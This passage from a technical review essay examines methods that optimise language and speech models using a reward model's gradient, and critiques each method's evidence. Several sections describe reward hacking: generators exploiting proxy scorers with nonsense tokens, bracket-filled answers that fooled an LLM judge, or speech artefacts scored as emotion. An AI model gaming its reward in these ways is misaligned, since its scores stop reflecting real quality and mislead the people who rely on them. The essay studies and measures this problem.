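The SEA and GGRO papers each test whether their gradient method is more prone than best-of-N to finding bad answers that score well. The gradient method looks better in both tests, although a stronger optimiser might be expected to find more such answers, as Branwen's PPO runs did.

Yuan and colleagues compared SEA with best-of-128 at a similar KL divergence from the original model, 3.91 for SEA and 3.86 for best-of-128. Three judge models gave SEA win rates of 90% to 93%, and best-of-128 win rates of 71% to 76%. But the divergences listed for best-of-N all match the theoretical formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$. No such formula exists for SEA, whose answers pass through noisy steps on the logits and then a rewrite. The two divergences were probably calculated differently, so it isn't clear that the two methods had moved equally far from the original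 model.

Lin and Zhang tested best-of-N and GGRO on MMLU-Pro questions with increasing amounts of computing time. As best-of-N went from 2 to 48 samples, it showed reward over-optimisation: its reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose at first and then fell. As GGRO went from one to eight versions per segment, its accuracy rose throughout, and its reward rose moderately and then levelled off.

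This result supports using GGRO, but it doesn't show that gradients make reward hacking less likely. GGRO chose among at most eight versions of a segment, while best-of-N chose among as many as 48 whole answers. At the same running time, GGRO optimised the reward less strongly, as its lower reward confirms. The same segment procedure without the gradient might have avoided reward hacking just as well.

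### Taking the gradient away

All three recent methods combine the gradient with other things that improve answers by themselves, such as extra samples, a rewrite, or exact scoring by the reward model. The way to separate them is to remove the gradient and keep the rest. SEA and GGRO have such tests:

| Test | Untouched model | Without reward gradient | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA, truthful answers, four starts (%) | 59 | 70 | 78 |
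| SEA, truthful answers, one start (%) | 59 | 72 | 69 |
| GGRO, ARC-Challenge (%) | 84.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| GGRO, MMLU-Pro (%) | 44.1 | 52.9 | 54.0 |

With four starting answers, SEA gained 19 points on truthfulness with the reward gradient and 11 without it. With one starting answer, it did slightly better without the gradient, but the difference was only three questions out of 100 and could easily be chance. Even for harmful answers, where SEA did best, most of the reduction occurred without the gradient. The rate fell from 66.0% to 19.6% without it and to 5.6% with it.

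Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains without the reward to random exploration. That is doubtful as the main cause, because harmful answers rose only from 5.6% to 6.7% when they removed the noise and kept the reward. The final rewrite could also explain the gains, since a model that tidies up an answer may also correct it or tone it down. They didn't test SEA without the rewrite, or best-of-N with one.

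For GGRO, resampling and re-scoring segments account for 9 of the 11 points gained on ARC-Challenge and nearly 9 of the 10 gained on MMLU-Pro. With the gradient, GGRO answers about two more questions correctly on each test, but the gradient may not be the cause, because the comparison also changes how text is generated. After an inserted token, GGRO's generator always takes its most probable continuation, while the version without the gradient samples its segments at random. A cleaner control would insert another plausible token at the same place and continue in the same way.

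GGRO's published formula for choosing the token has a minus sign in front of the reward gradient, so it selects the token with the lowest predicted reward. This may well be a misprint, like the sign in SEA's update. GGRO's segments received higher rewards than randomly sampled ones, which suggests that the code has the correct sign, but switching from random sampling to the most probable continuation could also have raised the rewards.

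*∇-Reasoner* reports how often the reward model rejected a proposed change, but it doesn't test accuracy without the gradient. In a series of eight random draws from the same distribution, the first answer is automatically the best so far, the second beats it half the time, the third beats both a third of the time, and so on. On average, 34% of the draws are the best so far, and the other 66% would be rejected. With the gradient, only 29% to 40% of proposals were rejected, depending on the model.

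This is the most favourable evidence for the gradient from the three methods, since its suggestions beat the current answer about twice as often as blind draws would. The comparison is not quite equal, because the blind draws were whole new answers, while *∇-Reasoner* kept the first part of its current answer and branched off at an uncertain token. A proposal also counts as successful if it has a higher reward, even if it is incorrect. That may be why the halved failure rate led to a gain of only one to four points over best-of-8 on MATH-500.

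PPLM's results suggest that a gradient should help more with outputs that the generator rarely produces by itself. ARC-Challenge doesn't test this, because Llama-3.1-8B already gets 84% of the questions right and a few resampled segments will often include a correct one. The AIME problems are a better test, since the base Qwen model's single most probable answers solved only two of the 30 in each year. On those problems, *∇-Reasoner* led best-of-8 by 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points, which is half a problem or less per exam. A reward model's gradient would have to point to the missing step of a proof, whereas a gradient computed from a list of topic words, as in PPLM, points directly to those words.

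## Experiments that train a generator by backpropagation

Several experiments have used the reward gradient to train the generator instead of revising its answers one at a time. One is the small 2023 project that Branwen's essay links to.

### A toy that learned to write "hand"

Sanjeevan Ahilan built that project, nanoChatGPT, to test whether backpropagating through a reward model could replace a policy gradient. The *nanochatgpt* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project to February 2023. By default, the generator is a tiny network with two layers and 32 numbers per embedding. It trains on Shakespeare and writes 32 tokens at a time.

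One experiment trained a generator to produce text containing the letters "and". A single line of code can check for these letters, but that check has no gradient, so a reward network first learned to predict its result. The generator then trained on the reward network's gradient, using straight-through Gumbel-softmax. It soon produced lines like "hand hand thousand the thousand the hand hand hand hand thousand".

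Both words contain "and", so the method worked as Ahilan intended. A single "hand" would have satisfied the rule, but the training code has no KL penalty, so nothing discouraged the generator from writing more. The toy experiment shows that a useful gradient can pass from a reward network through sampled tokens to a generator's weights. The project's policy-gradient option was unfinished, so the experiment doesn't show whether this works better than reinforcement learning. Ahilan wondered whether the method would scale to large models and invited others to find out.

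### GRADE: positive film reviews

In January 2026, Nel used a method called GRADE to train a much larger language model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Each prompt was the first sentence or two of a real review, and the generator added up to 64 tokens. The reward model was a frozen copy of the same network with a small classifier on top. Nel trained the classifier on 5,000 other reviews, and it told positive reviews from negative ones with over 90% accuracy.

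Nel compared two versions of GRADE with PPO and REINFORCE. All four methods used the same learning rate, a KL penalty strength of 0.1 and 250 training steps of 16 texts each. The test used prompts from 25,000 new reviews.

| Method | Test reward | Gradient noise | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| GRADE, plain Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
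| PPO | 0.510 | not reported | 1.5 hours |

The straight-through version did clearly better by this measure, but the test reward comes from the same classifier whose gradient trained the generator. Testing on new prompts shows that the generator hasn't just memorised its training prompts, but not whether it has learned to write positive reviews or to exploit the classifier. Nel reports no human ratings, scores from a second classifier or measure of fluency.

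The winning straight-through version also moved much further from the reference model. Its KL divergence reached about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's stayed near zero. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a divergence of 11 subtracts 1.1 from the total, which is more than the highest possible reward of 1. If the plotted divergence is the one in the training objective, the straight-through version ended with a total of about −0.34, and REINFORCE with about 0.6. The straight-through version would then have done worse on its own objective than an untrained generator, which has no divergence and can't score below 0. Either the penalty hardly affected the training or the plot uses a different scale.

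A divergence of 11 is large compared with what best-of-N needs. If the model continues a prompt positively half the time, the better of two samples is positive 75% of the time, and the formula from the previous section gives a divergence of only 0.19. Real prompts can be harder, since some reviews open with a complaint and rarely turn positive, but raising the reward to 0.763 still shouldn't require a divergence anywhere near 11.

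REINFORCE's near-zero divergence means it had barely changed the model, so its score of 0.617 is probably close to the untrained model's, which Nel doesn't report. PPO scored lower, so it may have made the model worse. Both methods had only 4,000 sampled texts to learn from, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million. The experiment suggests that a straight-through gradient can change a generator quickly when samples are scarce. It is weak evidence about which method does better when reinforcement learning has enough samples. REINFORCE could also have taken twice as many steps in the time GRADE needed.

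### Noise that contradicts the theory

Nel attributes GRADE's success to its low gradient noise, and supports this with a proposition that the variance of the Gumbel-softmax gradient never exceeds that of the policy gradient under "mild regularity conditions". Yet in Nel's own experiment, the plain Gumbel-softmax version was over 1,000 times as noisy as REINFORCE. The proof is only a sketch that relies on an analogy with continuous outputs, and the claim isn't true in general even for continuous outputs. The rippling reward $\cos(kx)$ from an earlier section is a counter-example.

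The plain version's gradient norm sometimes exceeded 200, similar to the exploding gradients in the simulated robot Ant. The soft tokens may be the cause. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps but stopped after 250, when the temperature was still about 1.82. At that temperature, the three candidates after `A2A`, whose probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, would get weights of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17 if the random noise were zero. The generator therefore received blends of tokens that were more mixed than its own probabilities, up to 64 in a row, though it had been trained only on real tokens.

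The reward model also seems to have handled soft text poorly. The plain version's soft text scored about 0.35 in training, but real tokens from the same generator scored 0.590 at test time. The straight-through version avoids this mismatch because both networks receive real tokens.

Its noise of 0.003 is weak evidence of an informative gradient, because multiplying every gradient by a tenth would lower this figure without making the gradient any more informative. Nel doesn't give the noise relative to the average gradient, which is the measure that matters. The paper is also inconsistent about whether these figures are variances or standard deviations.

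The significance tests are weak evidence too, because they compare rewards from the last 50 steps of training, and successive steps of one run are not independent experiments. A second run with a different random seed could have turned out differently. The straight-through version scored 0.686 in validation and 0.763 in the test, probably because the final model had trained for longer, since validation took place every 100 steps and the reward was still rising. Nel takes the increase as a sign that the model generalises well. A more convincing experiment would repeat each run several times, compare the methods at equal divergence and have people read the reviews.

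### DiffRO: speech that a recogniser can read

The best evidence for training by backpropagation comes from speech. CosyVoice 2, a text-to-speech system from Alibaba, uses a language model with half a billion parameters to turn text into speech tokens, which are discrete codes for short stretches of sound. Two other networks turn the tokens into audio. The language model samples one token at a time, so it presents the same obstacle to backpropagation as a text generator.

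Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, get around it with Gumbel-softmax. Their method, DiffRO, works as follows:

1. The language model reads a sentence and produces speech tokens through Gumbel-softmax.
2. A speech recogniser that takes tokens instead of sound tries to recover the sentence from them.
3. The reward is the log-probability that the recogniser gives to the correct sentence.
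4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this reward through the recogniser and the speech tokens to the language model's weights.

The recogniser takes the language model's own tokens as input, so the two models share a vocabulary. This also saves computation, because the system doesn't need to produce audio during training. The reward is better defined than one that has to predict musical taste, because the recogniser only has to identify the words in the tokens, and the correct words are known in advance.

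Gao and colleagues compared DiffRO with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of outputs. DPO raises the probability of the better output relative to that of the worse one, without a separate reward model. For each text, the researchers generated five recordings and chose a good and a bad one by accuracy and by similarity to the intended speaker's voice. They then measured the word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong:

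| Model | Chinese | English | Hard Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 1.56 | 2.75 | 6.91 | 9.13 | 7.43 |
| with DiffRO | 0.78 | 1.89 | 5.58 | 6.36 | 5.41 |
| CosyVoice 2 fine-tuned on five speakers | 1.50 | 4.26 | 7.90 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| with DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 6.74 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
| with DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 5.83 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

DiffRO halved the original model's error rate in Chinese and beat DPO on all five tests. The scoring used the finished audio and recognisers other than the one that supplied the reward, which makes the result much more convincing than GRADE's. Recognisers may still share biases, for example towards slow and exaggerated speech, so a lower error rate doesn't guarantee that people will like the audio.

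The comparison with DPO isn't entirely fair, because DPO was also trained to preserve the speaker's voice, and the paper doesn't report how well either method preserved it. DPO also learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it is a weaker stand-in for reinforcement learning than GRPO, which samples from the current generator.

### What listeners heard

Gao and colleagues then extended the reward model to predict other properties of speech, such as emotion, age and audio quality. They asked for happy, sad or angry speech, and an emotion classifier recognised the intended emotion in 90% of cases on average, up from 77%. The generator had learned to add laughter, sobs and breaths. But the same classifier had labelled the emotions in the reward model's training data, so the generator could have scored well by learning the classifier's quirks. The generator had much less influence on audio quality,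 which depends mostly on the later networks.

A listening test by a group that included members of the same team suggests that something like this did happen. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, trained CosyVoice 2 to speak with five emotions and asked 20 native Mandarin speakers to rate 50 sentences from each version. These are the average ratings on a five-point scale:

| Version | Emotion | Naturalness |
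|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Fine-tuned on emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| RRPO | 3.78 | 3.81 |

DiffRO made the speech more emotional than ordinary fine-tuning did, but a little less natural. Wang and colleagues heard unnatural mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the reward model apparently scored as emotional. The confidence intervals for naturalness overlap (3.72 ± 0.07 and 3.61 ± 0.13), so the loss is less certain than the paper's phrase "substantially lower" suggests.

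RRPO uses the same gradient method with a more robust reward model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the emotion predictor on 10,000 labelled recordings. They softened the labels to make its predictions less confident, mixed pieces of different recordings together, and trained it on inputs shifted in the direction that increased its error most. That last step uses the reward model's own gradient to find and correct its weaknesses, which is close to what Branwen hoped to do with optimised tunes.

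Listeners gave RRPO the highest ratings for both emotion and naturalness. This may be partly due to the new recordings, which people had labelled by hand, whereas the original reward model was trained on another network's labels. The listening test had no version with the new recordings but without the three changes. It also had no version trained by GRPO, so it doesn't show whether the clicks come from backpropagation or would appear under any method that optimised hard enough against the same reward model.

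### DiffRO against GRPO

In September 2025, Alibaba's team published a direct comparison. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, trained CosyVoice 2 with DiffRO, with GRPO and with combinations of the two. They used the same training texts for all of them and a KL penalty of 0.1, and GRPO sampled eight versions of each text. The table gives word error rates, where lower is better, and similarity to the intended speaker's voice, where higher is better:

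| Method | Chinese error | English error | Chinese similarity | English similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.28 | 6.07 | 77.64 | 70.87 |
| GRPO | 3.71 | 5.97 | 77.26 | 70.26 |
| DiffRO | 3.42 | 5.69 | 77.00 | 70.01 |
| Both, on all samples | 3.78 | 6.24 | 77.04 | 70.13 |
| Both, with filtering | 3.38 | 5.40 | 76.73 | 69.97 |
| Both, with filtering and a duration reward | 3.33 | 5.28 | 77.37 | 70.41 |

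DiffRO cut the error rate by 20% in Chinese and 6% in English, while GRPO cut it by 13% and 2%. DiffRO also reduced similarity to the speaker's voice slightly more than GRPO did, though both reductions were below one point.

Simply adding the two methods worked less well than using DiffRO alone, and in English it was worse than no further training. Gao and colleagues traced the problem to bad samples. GRPO needs varied samples, so the generator draws its tokens fairly randomly, and some of the resulting sequences repeat a token endlessly. Following the reward gradient at such a sequence would improve it slightly but leave it nonsense, and training on these gradients did harm. They therefore applied the DiffRO gradient only to samples that scored above their group's average. GRPO made those samples more probable while DiffRO adjusted them to score still higher, and the combination beat either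 method alone.

A generator can also raise its score from a recogniser by speaking slowly, which the duration reward is meant to discourage. It subtracts points in proportion to how far a sample's length is from the group's median. If the median is 200 tokens, a sample of 250 tokens loses 0.25. DiffRO can't easily use such a rule, because a sequence's length changes in whole tokens and has no gradient. GRPO needs only the reward's value, so it could correct a fault that DiffRO's reward gradient would have left alone.

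All the methods improved on the original model in the first 1,000 steps, but after about 1,500 steps, GRPO and the unfiltered combination deteriorated rapidly, while DiffRO stayed stable. This result favours DiffRO, and one might have expected the opposite, because gradient methods can find adversarial inputs. But the paper doesn't explain the collapse or report other settings for GRPO, whose results depend a good deal on settings such as the learning rate and group size.

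The two methods also seem to have used different rewards. DiffRO maximised the log-probability of the correct sentence, while the paper describes GRPO's reward as recognition accuracy. If the recogniser gets every word right in all eight samples, their accuracies are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from the group, whereas the log-probability can still rise, for example from 90% confidence to 95%. With an error rate near 4%, this must happen for many short sentences. Giving GRPO the log-probability as its reward would have shown how much of DiffRO's lead comes from the gradient and how much from a more detailed score.

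DiffRO's results are still the strongest evidence in this section for replacing the policy gradient, and Alibaba later used the method in CosyVoice 3. But the results come from a task with a known right answer and a reward that responds to each word separately, whereas a story's quality can't be judged from a few neighbouring tokens.

### Keeping GRPO out of a rut

The combination that worked best for speech added a gradient to reinforcement learning. Frost Training, from Renard and colleagues, does the same for text by adding checked token swaps to GRPO. Its best answers were better than those of plain GRPO, but its typical answers were not.

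The samples for one story show why. The story opened with "I live in Astoria, Oregon," and the generator had to write eight tokens connecting this to a later passage that began with "and gloomy weather". After 8,000 steps, all eight of GRPO's samples repeated the opening word for word, while Frost Training's samples included "a small town with a lot of rain".

Renard and colleagues checked 30 prompts at this stage. GRPO's best sample was a copy of the opening on 19 of them. On 19, all eight of its samples had the same reward, so the reward no longer produced any update. None of Frost Training's groups had this problem. A successful swap makes one sample better than the rest, so the reward can produce an update again.

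Copying the opening is the same kind of trap as Branwen's "CreamPot". The frozen language model that supplies the reward assigns high probability to repeated text, so a copy gets a decent score with little risk. According to Renard and colleagues, GRPO often stopped copying eventually, while Frost Training avoided this phase.

On the 30 prompts, the best of Frost Training's eight samples had an average log-probability of −172.8, compared with −181.5 for GRPO. The difference corresponds to a text about 6,000 times as probable. The average over all samples was nearly the same, at about −183 and −184. Frost Training's best sample was more probable than GRPO's on 25 prompts, including 10 of the 11 on which GRPO wasn't copying. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from GRPO's collapse, although 11 prompts is a small sample.

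The advantage also held for connecting passages of 4 and 12 tokens, and doubling the number of samples per prompt made little difference to either method. But all these passages are very short. In a text of several hundred tokens, changing a single token seldom fixes a problem, and the best swap may depend on others that the program hasn't made yet. Renard and colleagues also used one learning rate and one simple form of GRPO, and they acknowledge that other variants need testing. A bonus for varied output might have prevented much of the copying without any gradient.

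A high reward didn't guarantee a good text, either. In one story, the methods had to connect "Once upon a time, in a village" to "and learning new things every day!" Of eight samples from each method, the one with the highest reward was ", there lived a curious kiwi named" for GRPO and "there lived a curious Kiwi who loved" for Frost Training. Neither leads grammatically into what follows, and GRPO's had the higher reward.

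### Dividing the credit among tokens

GRPO trains models to write long chains of reasoning, although one would expect it to struggle with long answers because it gives every token in an answer the same credit. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the generator's backward pass supplies some of the missing detail about individual tokens.

A transformer uses attention to compute each token's probabilities partly from its internal states at earlier positions. When GRPO makes a late token more probable, the gradient flows back through attention and adjusts how the network processes the earlier tokens, so the earlier computation comes to support the later computation. The only path the gradient does not take is through the sampling itself, where different logits would have produced a different early token.

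Asadulaev and colleagues estimate that the size of the missing part at each position is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{H}{\log |V|}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the generator's next-token probabilities, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ is a constant that depends on the embeddings. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the three candidates after `A2A` have an entropy of 0.83, which gives $0.28\,C$. A nearly certain token with an entropy of 0.05 gives $0.07\,C$. Since language models are fairly sure of most tokens, the missing part should usually be small.

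This may help explain why policy gradients work better than expected given their noise. But GRPO still doesn't use the reward model's gradient, because the reward enters its update as a plain number. The bound is also loosest where the generator is unsure, and those are often the tokens where the choice matters.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, tested whether the slope adds anything. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge reads an answer and a criterion, such as whether the answer mentions a particular risk, and writes "True" or "False". Ordinary GRPO would turn these verdicts into one score for the whole answer. Grad2Reward divides each score among the tokens:

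$$b_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} \log p(\text{True}), \qquad r_t = r\,\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $b_t$ is a linear estimate of how much that token contributed to the verdict. The softmax turns these estimates into shares of the reward $r$. For three tokens with estimates of 2, 1 and 0, a reward of 1 and a temperature of 1, the shares would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

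Each token then gets credit for its own share and all later ones, so the three tokens would get 1, 0.33 and 0.09. This can give late tokens too little credit. If the last token turned a failing answer into a passing one, it would still get only 0.09, whereas ordinary GRPO would give it the full reward. The update is therefore a biased estimate of the true gradient. But a bad estimate of a token's contribution can only misdirect the credit, because the reward for the actual text still sets the total. No gradient has to pass through the sampled tokens to the generator.

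Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on four sets of questions. Two larger models not used in training graded the answers. Grad2Reward beat ordinary GRPO in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points out of 100. It also beat RuscaRL, a stronger method that uses the criteria to guide exploration, in 20 of the 24. In the two training runs they plotted, GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same score. The difference in time would be smaller, because Grad2Reward runs an extra backward pass through the judge.

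A further test tries to isolate what the gradient contributes. It replaces $b_t$ with the mere size of the gradient, which shows how sensitive the verdict is to a token but not whether the token helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even this beats ordinary GRPO, but their table has an error. The row for GRPO repeats the scores of the untrained model. With the correct scores from their main results, the comparison for the smallest model looks like this:

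| Credit for each token | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| By gradient size, $L_1$ | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| By gradient size, $L_2$ | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

Dividing the credit according to gradient size is no better on average than dividing it equally. The correction weakens one of the paper's claims but strengthens the case for its method. All three gradient versions assign credit to each token separately, but only the one that uses the gradient's direction improves on GRPO overall. The direction therefore seems to help identify which words contributed to the reward, at least for a model of this size and in what appears to be a single run of each version.

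## What the optimiser finds: adversarial and off-manifold outputs

Grad2Reward uses the gradient only to divide up a score that a real answer has already received. Methods that climb the gradient look for new inputs with higher scores, and may end up with a vector that matches no token, a string of real tokens that makes no sense, or fluent output that scores higher than its quality justifies. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tokens never produces the first of these, but it does produce the other two.

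### Vectors that match no token

Suppose the score rises steadily in one direction of GPT-2's 768-dimensional embedding space. An optimiser that can choose any vector of normal length will choose one pointing exactly in that direction. If the 50,257 token embeddings pointed in random directions, the best of them would gain only about 15% as much as the optimiser's vector. Real embeddings form clusters, so the true figure will differ, but rounding the vector to a token may still lose much of the gain.

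Branwen's warning about BERT and T5 concerned experiments that apply feature visualisation to text. Feature visualisation adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen part of an image network. It suits images because a slightly changed pixel is still a valid pixel. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) adapted the technique to text. In later experiments on individual BERT neurons, the optimised vectors generally couldn't be translated into words.

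A generator may also be unable to process its own soft tokens. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reason in soft tokens and write only the final answer in real ones. Each soft token mixed at most five candidates, using Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.1. The candidates were the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. With these settings, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 61.4% on five maths tests, about the same as the 61.3% it averaged with ordinary GRPO. Training collapsed when the researchers either raised the temperature to 0.25 or removed the 95% limit.

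Both changes blend the tokens more. If the noisy totals of the two leading tokens differ by 0.2, the leader gets 88% of their combined weight at a temperature of 0.1, but only 69% at 0.25. The 95% limit matters most when one token has nearly all the probability. With the limit, a token with a probability of 0.97 is the only candidate, so the soft token is identical to a real one. Without it, the mixture can also include up to four unlikely tokens.

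Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to soft tokens outside the part of the embedding space the model had learned to process. Their evidence is indirect. The KL divergence from the starting model rose substantially, but that could happen in almost any collapse, and they don't report how far the soft tokens were from real embeddings. They do give evidence against another common cause, a numerical mismatch between the sampling and training software.

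The reward gradient can't have caused this collapse, because SofT-GRPO uses a policy gradient and its reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The danger comes from feeding soft tokens back into the generator, which Nel's plain Gumbel-softmax version also did.

### Real tokens that make no sense

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to end up with real tokens. The program keeps a set of continuous vectors and rounds them to the nearest token embeddings before each forward pass. It then computes the gradient at the rounded vectors and applies it to the continuous ones. Rounding ensures that the final prompt consists of real tokens, but does nothing to make them form a sentence.

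In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used gradient ascent with Gumbel-softmax to find short word sequences that activate a chosen neuron. These sequences activated the neuron more strongly than those found by a simple search of real text. If a reward model behaves the same way, its highest-scoring inputs will not be ordinary writing.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* adapts a method for optimising discrete tokens to look for a range of prompts, from very fluent ones with moderate activation to less fluent ones with high activation. No other prompt found is better than any of these on both counts. Applied to a reward model, such a range would show how much of a gain in score depends on giving up fluency.

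Reinforcement learning also produces nonsense that scores well. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train small Qwen models on school maths, with another language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and marked each response from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, the marks rose sharply while the true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The researchers saw responses full of excess brackets and new HTML tags, which made the judge's marks unreliable. The accuracy of one model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5% of the test problems before training to 1.9% afterwards.

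### Normal output with a misleading score

The speech experiments with DiffRO include a case where the reward model's score and the finished product came apart. Gao and colleagues trained the generator to aim for a quality score of 2, 3 or 4 on a five-level scale. Their reward model scored the speech tokens, and a separate automatic system, DNSMOS, scored the finished audio. The researchers also converted the audio back into tokens and scored those with the reward model:

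| Target | Generated tokens | Finished audio | Audio converted back to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the generated tokens' score fell by 1.62 points, but the audio's score fell by only 0.07. The two scores come from different systems, which might explain some of the gap. The last column removes that difference, and the score there still fell by only 0.41. About three quarters of the change in score was therefore lost in converting the tokens to sound and back.

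Gao and colleagues explain that the generator learned to write noisy tokens, but that the networks that turn tokens into audio removed the noise because they had been trained on clean recordings. The generator therefore met its target with little effect on the sound. This did no harm because the target was bad audio, but the same thing could happen when a developer wants better audio. With a target of 4, the token score rose by 0.14 and the audio score by 0.02, although the audio was already close to the target.

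### Why high scores lead away from the training data

Any learned score is the true quality plus an error. The error tends to be small for texts like those in the training data and larger for other texts. Suppose that quality and error both average zero among familiar texts and among unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, while the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar texts and 3 for unfamiliar ones.

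About one familiar text in 6,000 then scores above 4, compared with one unfamiliar text in 10, so an optimiser will find such scores about 600 times as often among unfamiliar texts. But unfamiliar texts that score exactly 4 have an average true quality of only 0.4, compared with 3.2 for familiar ones. This also assumes that unfamiliar texts are as good on average as familiar ones, which is generous, since most possible strings of tokens are worthless.

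This argument applies to every optimiser, but gradient ascent is particularly vulnerable because it can move far from its starting point without anyone sampling the texts in between. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) starts from this problem for designs such as proteins and robot bodies. A network learns to predict quality from a fixed dataset, and gradient ascent then searches for a better design but finds ones whose quality the network overestimates.

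Their remedy is to run the ascent during training and push down the scores it reaches. The loss for the predictor $f$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ascent}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f(x)]\right),$$

where $y$ is the measured quality and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If tunes in the dataset average a score of 1 and gradient ascent raises them to 6, the second term is $5\alpha$, and training lowers the scores of the optimised tunes relative to the real ones. Branwen could have done this without rating any more tunes. The drawback is that the correction also lowers the scores of optimised tunes that really are better.

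### How true quality rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the consequences for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and the researchers optimised text against a proxy while tracking the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed these curves:

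$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak is at $d = 2$, or a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. Taking more samples than this raises the proxy's score but lowers the gold score. With larger proxies and more training data, the gold score rose further before it fell.

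In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. Under Dr.GRPO, a simplified version of GRPO, the gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy score kept rising. The proxy's agreement with the gold model about the generator's current summaries fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing. Near that level, neither the proxy's scores nor its gradient can be relied on to lead any optimiser to a better summary.

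### Do gradients exploit a reward model more than sampling does?

If two methods fully maximise the same KL-penalised objective, they reach the same distribution and so exploit the reward model to the same degree. Real training stops well short of that maximum, so the result also depends on the path each method takes towards it.

Methods are hard to compare at equal KL divergence because the divergence doesn't show by itself how much a method has exploited the reward model. Leo Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-N for the same improvement, since it also changes the text in ways that don't affect the reward. Even two runs of reinforcement learning can differ in gold score at the same divergence. Ackermann and colleagues regularly replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current generator. For a 1-billion-parameter summariser,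 this gave higher gold scores than any fixed penalty strength that they tried, even at similar distances from the starting model.

With equal computation, gradient ascent will probably find more of the reward model's faults than reinforcement learning will. HotFlip's gradient-guided character changes fooled its classifier far more often than random changes did. Reinforcement learning can also only reward what the generator happens to write. Suppose an odd phrase raises the score by 10 points but has a probability of $e^{-40}$ under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a generator that always wrote it would incur a penalty of only 4 points, so the phrase would be worth using. A gradient could point to the phrase directly, but two million samples would almost certainly never contain it, although reinforcement learning might reach it gradually through similar phrases that also score well.

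The experiments in earlier sections don't show the harm this reasoning predicts. GGRO resisted reward hacking better than best-of-N, and DiffRO stayed stable longer than GRPO, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the gradient. A direct test would give both methods the same starting generator and the same proxy, then compare their gold scores at equal proxy scores as well as at equal divergence and computation.

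### Making unlikely text expensive

The simplest defence is to add the text's log-probability under a language model to the objective, as *∇-Reasoner* does. This works very well against nonsense. If the model gives the tokens of ordinary prose an average log-probability of −3, and those of a random string −10, the difference over 100 tokens is 700. With a weight of 0.1 on this term, the random string would need 70 extra points of reward to match the prose's total score.

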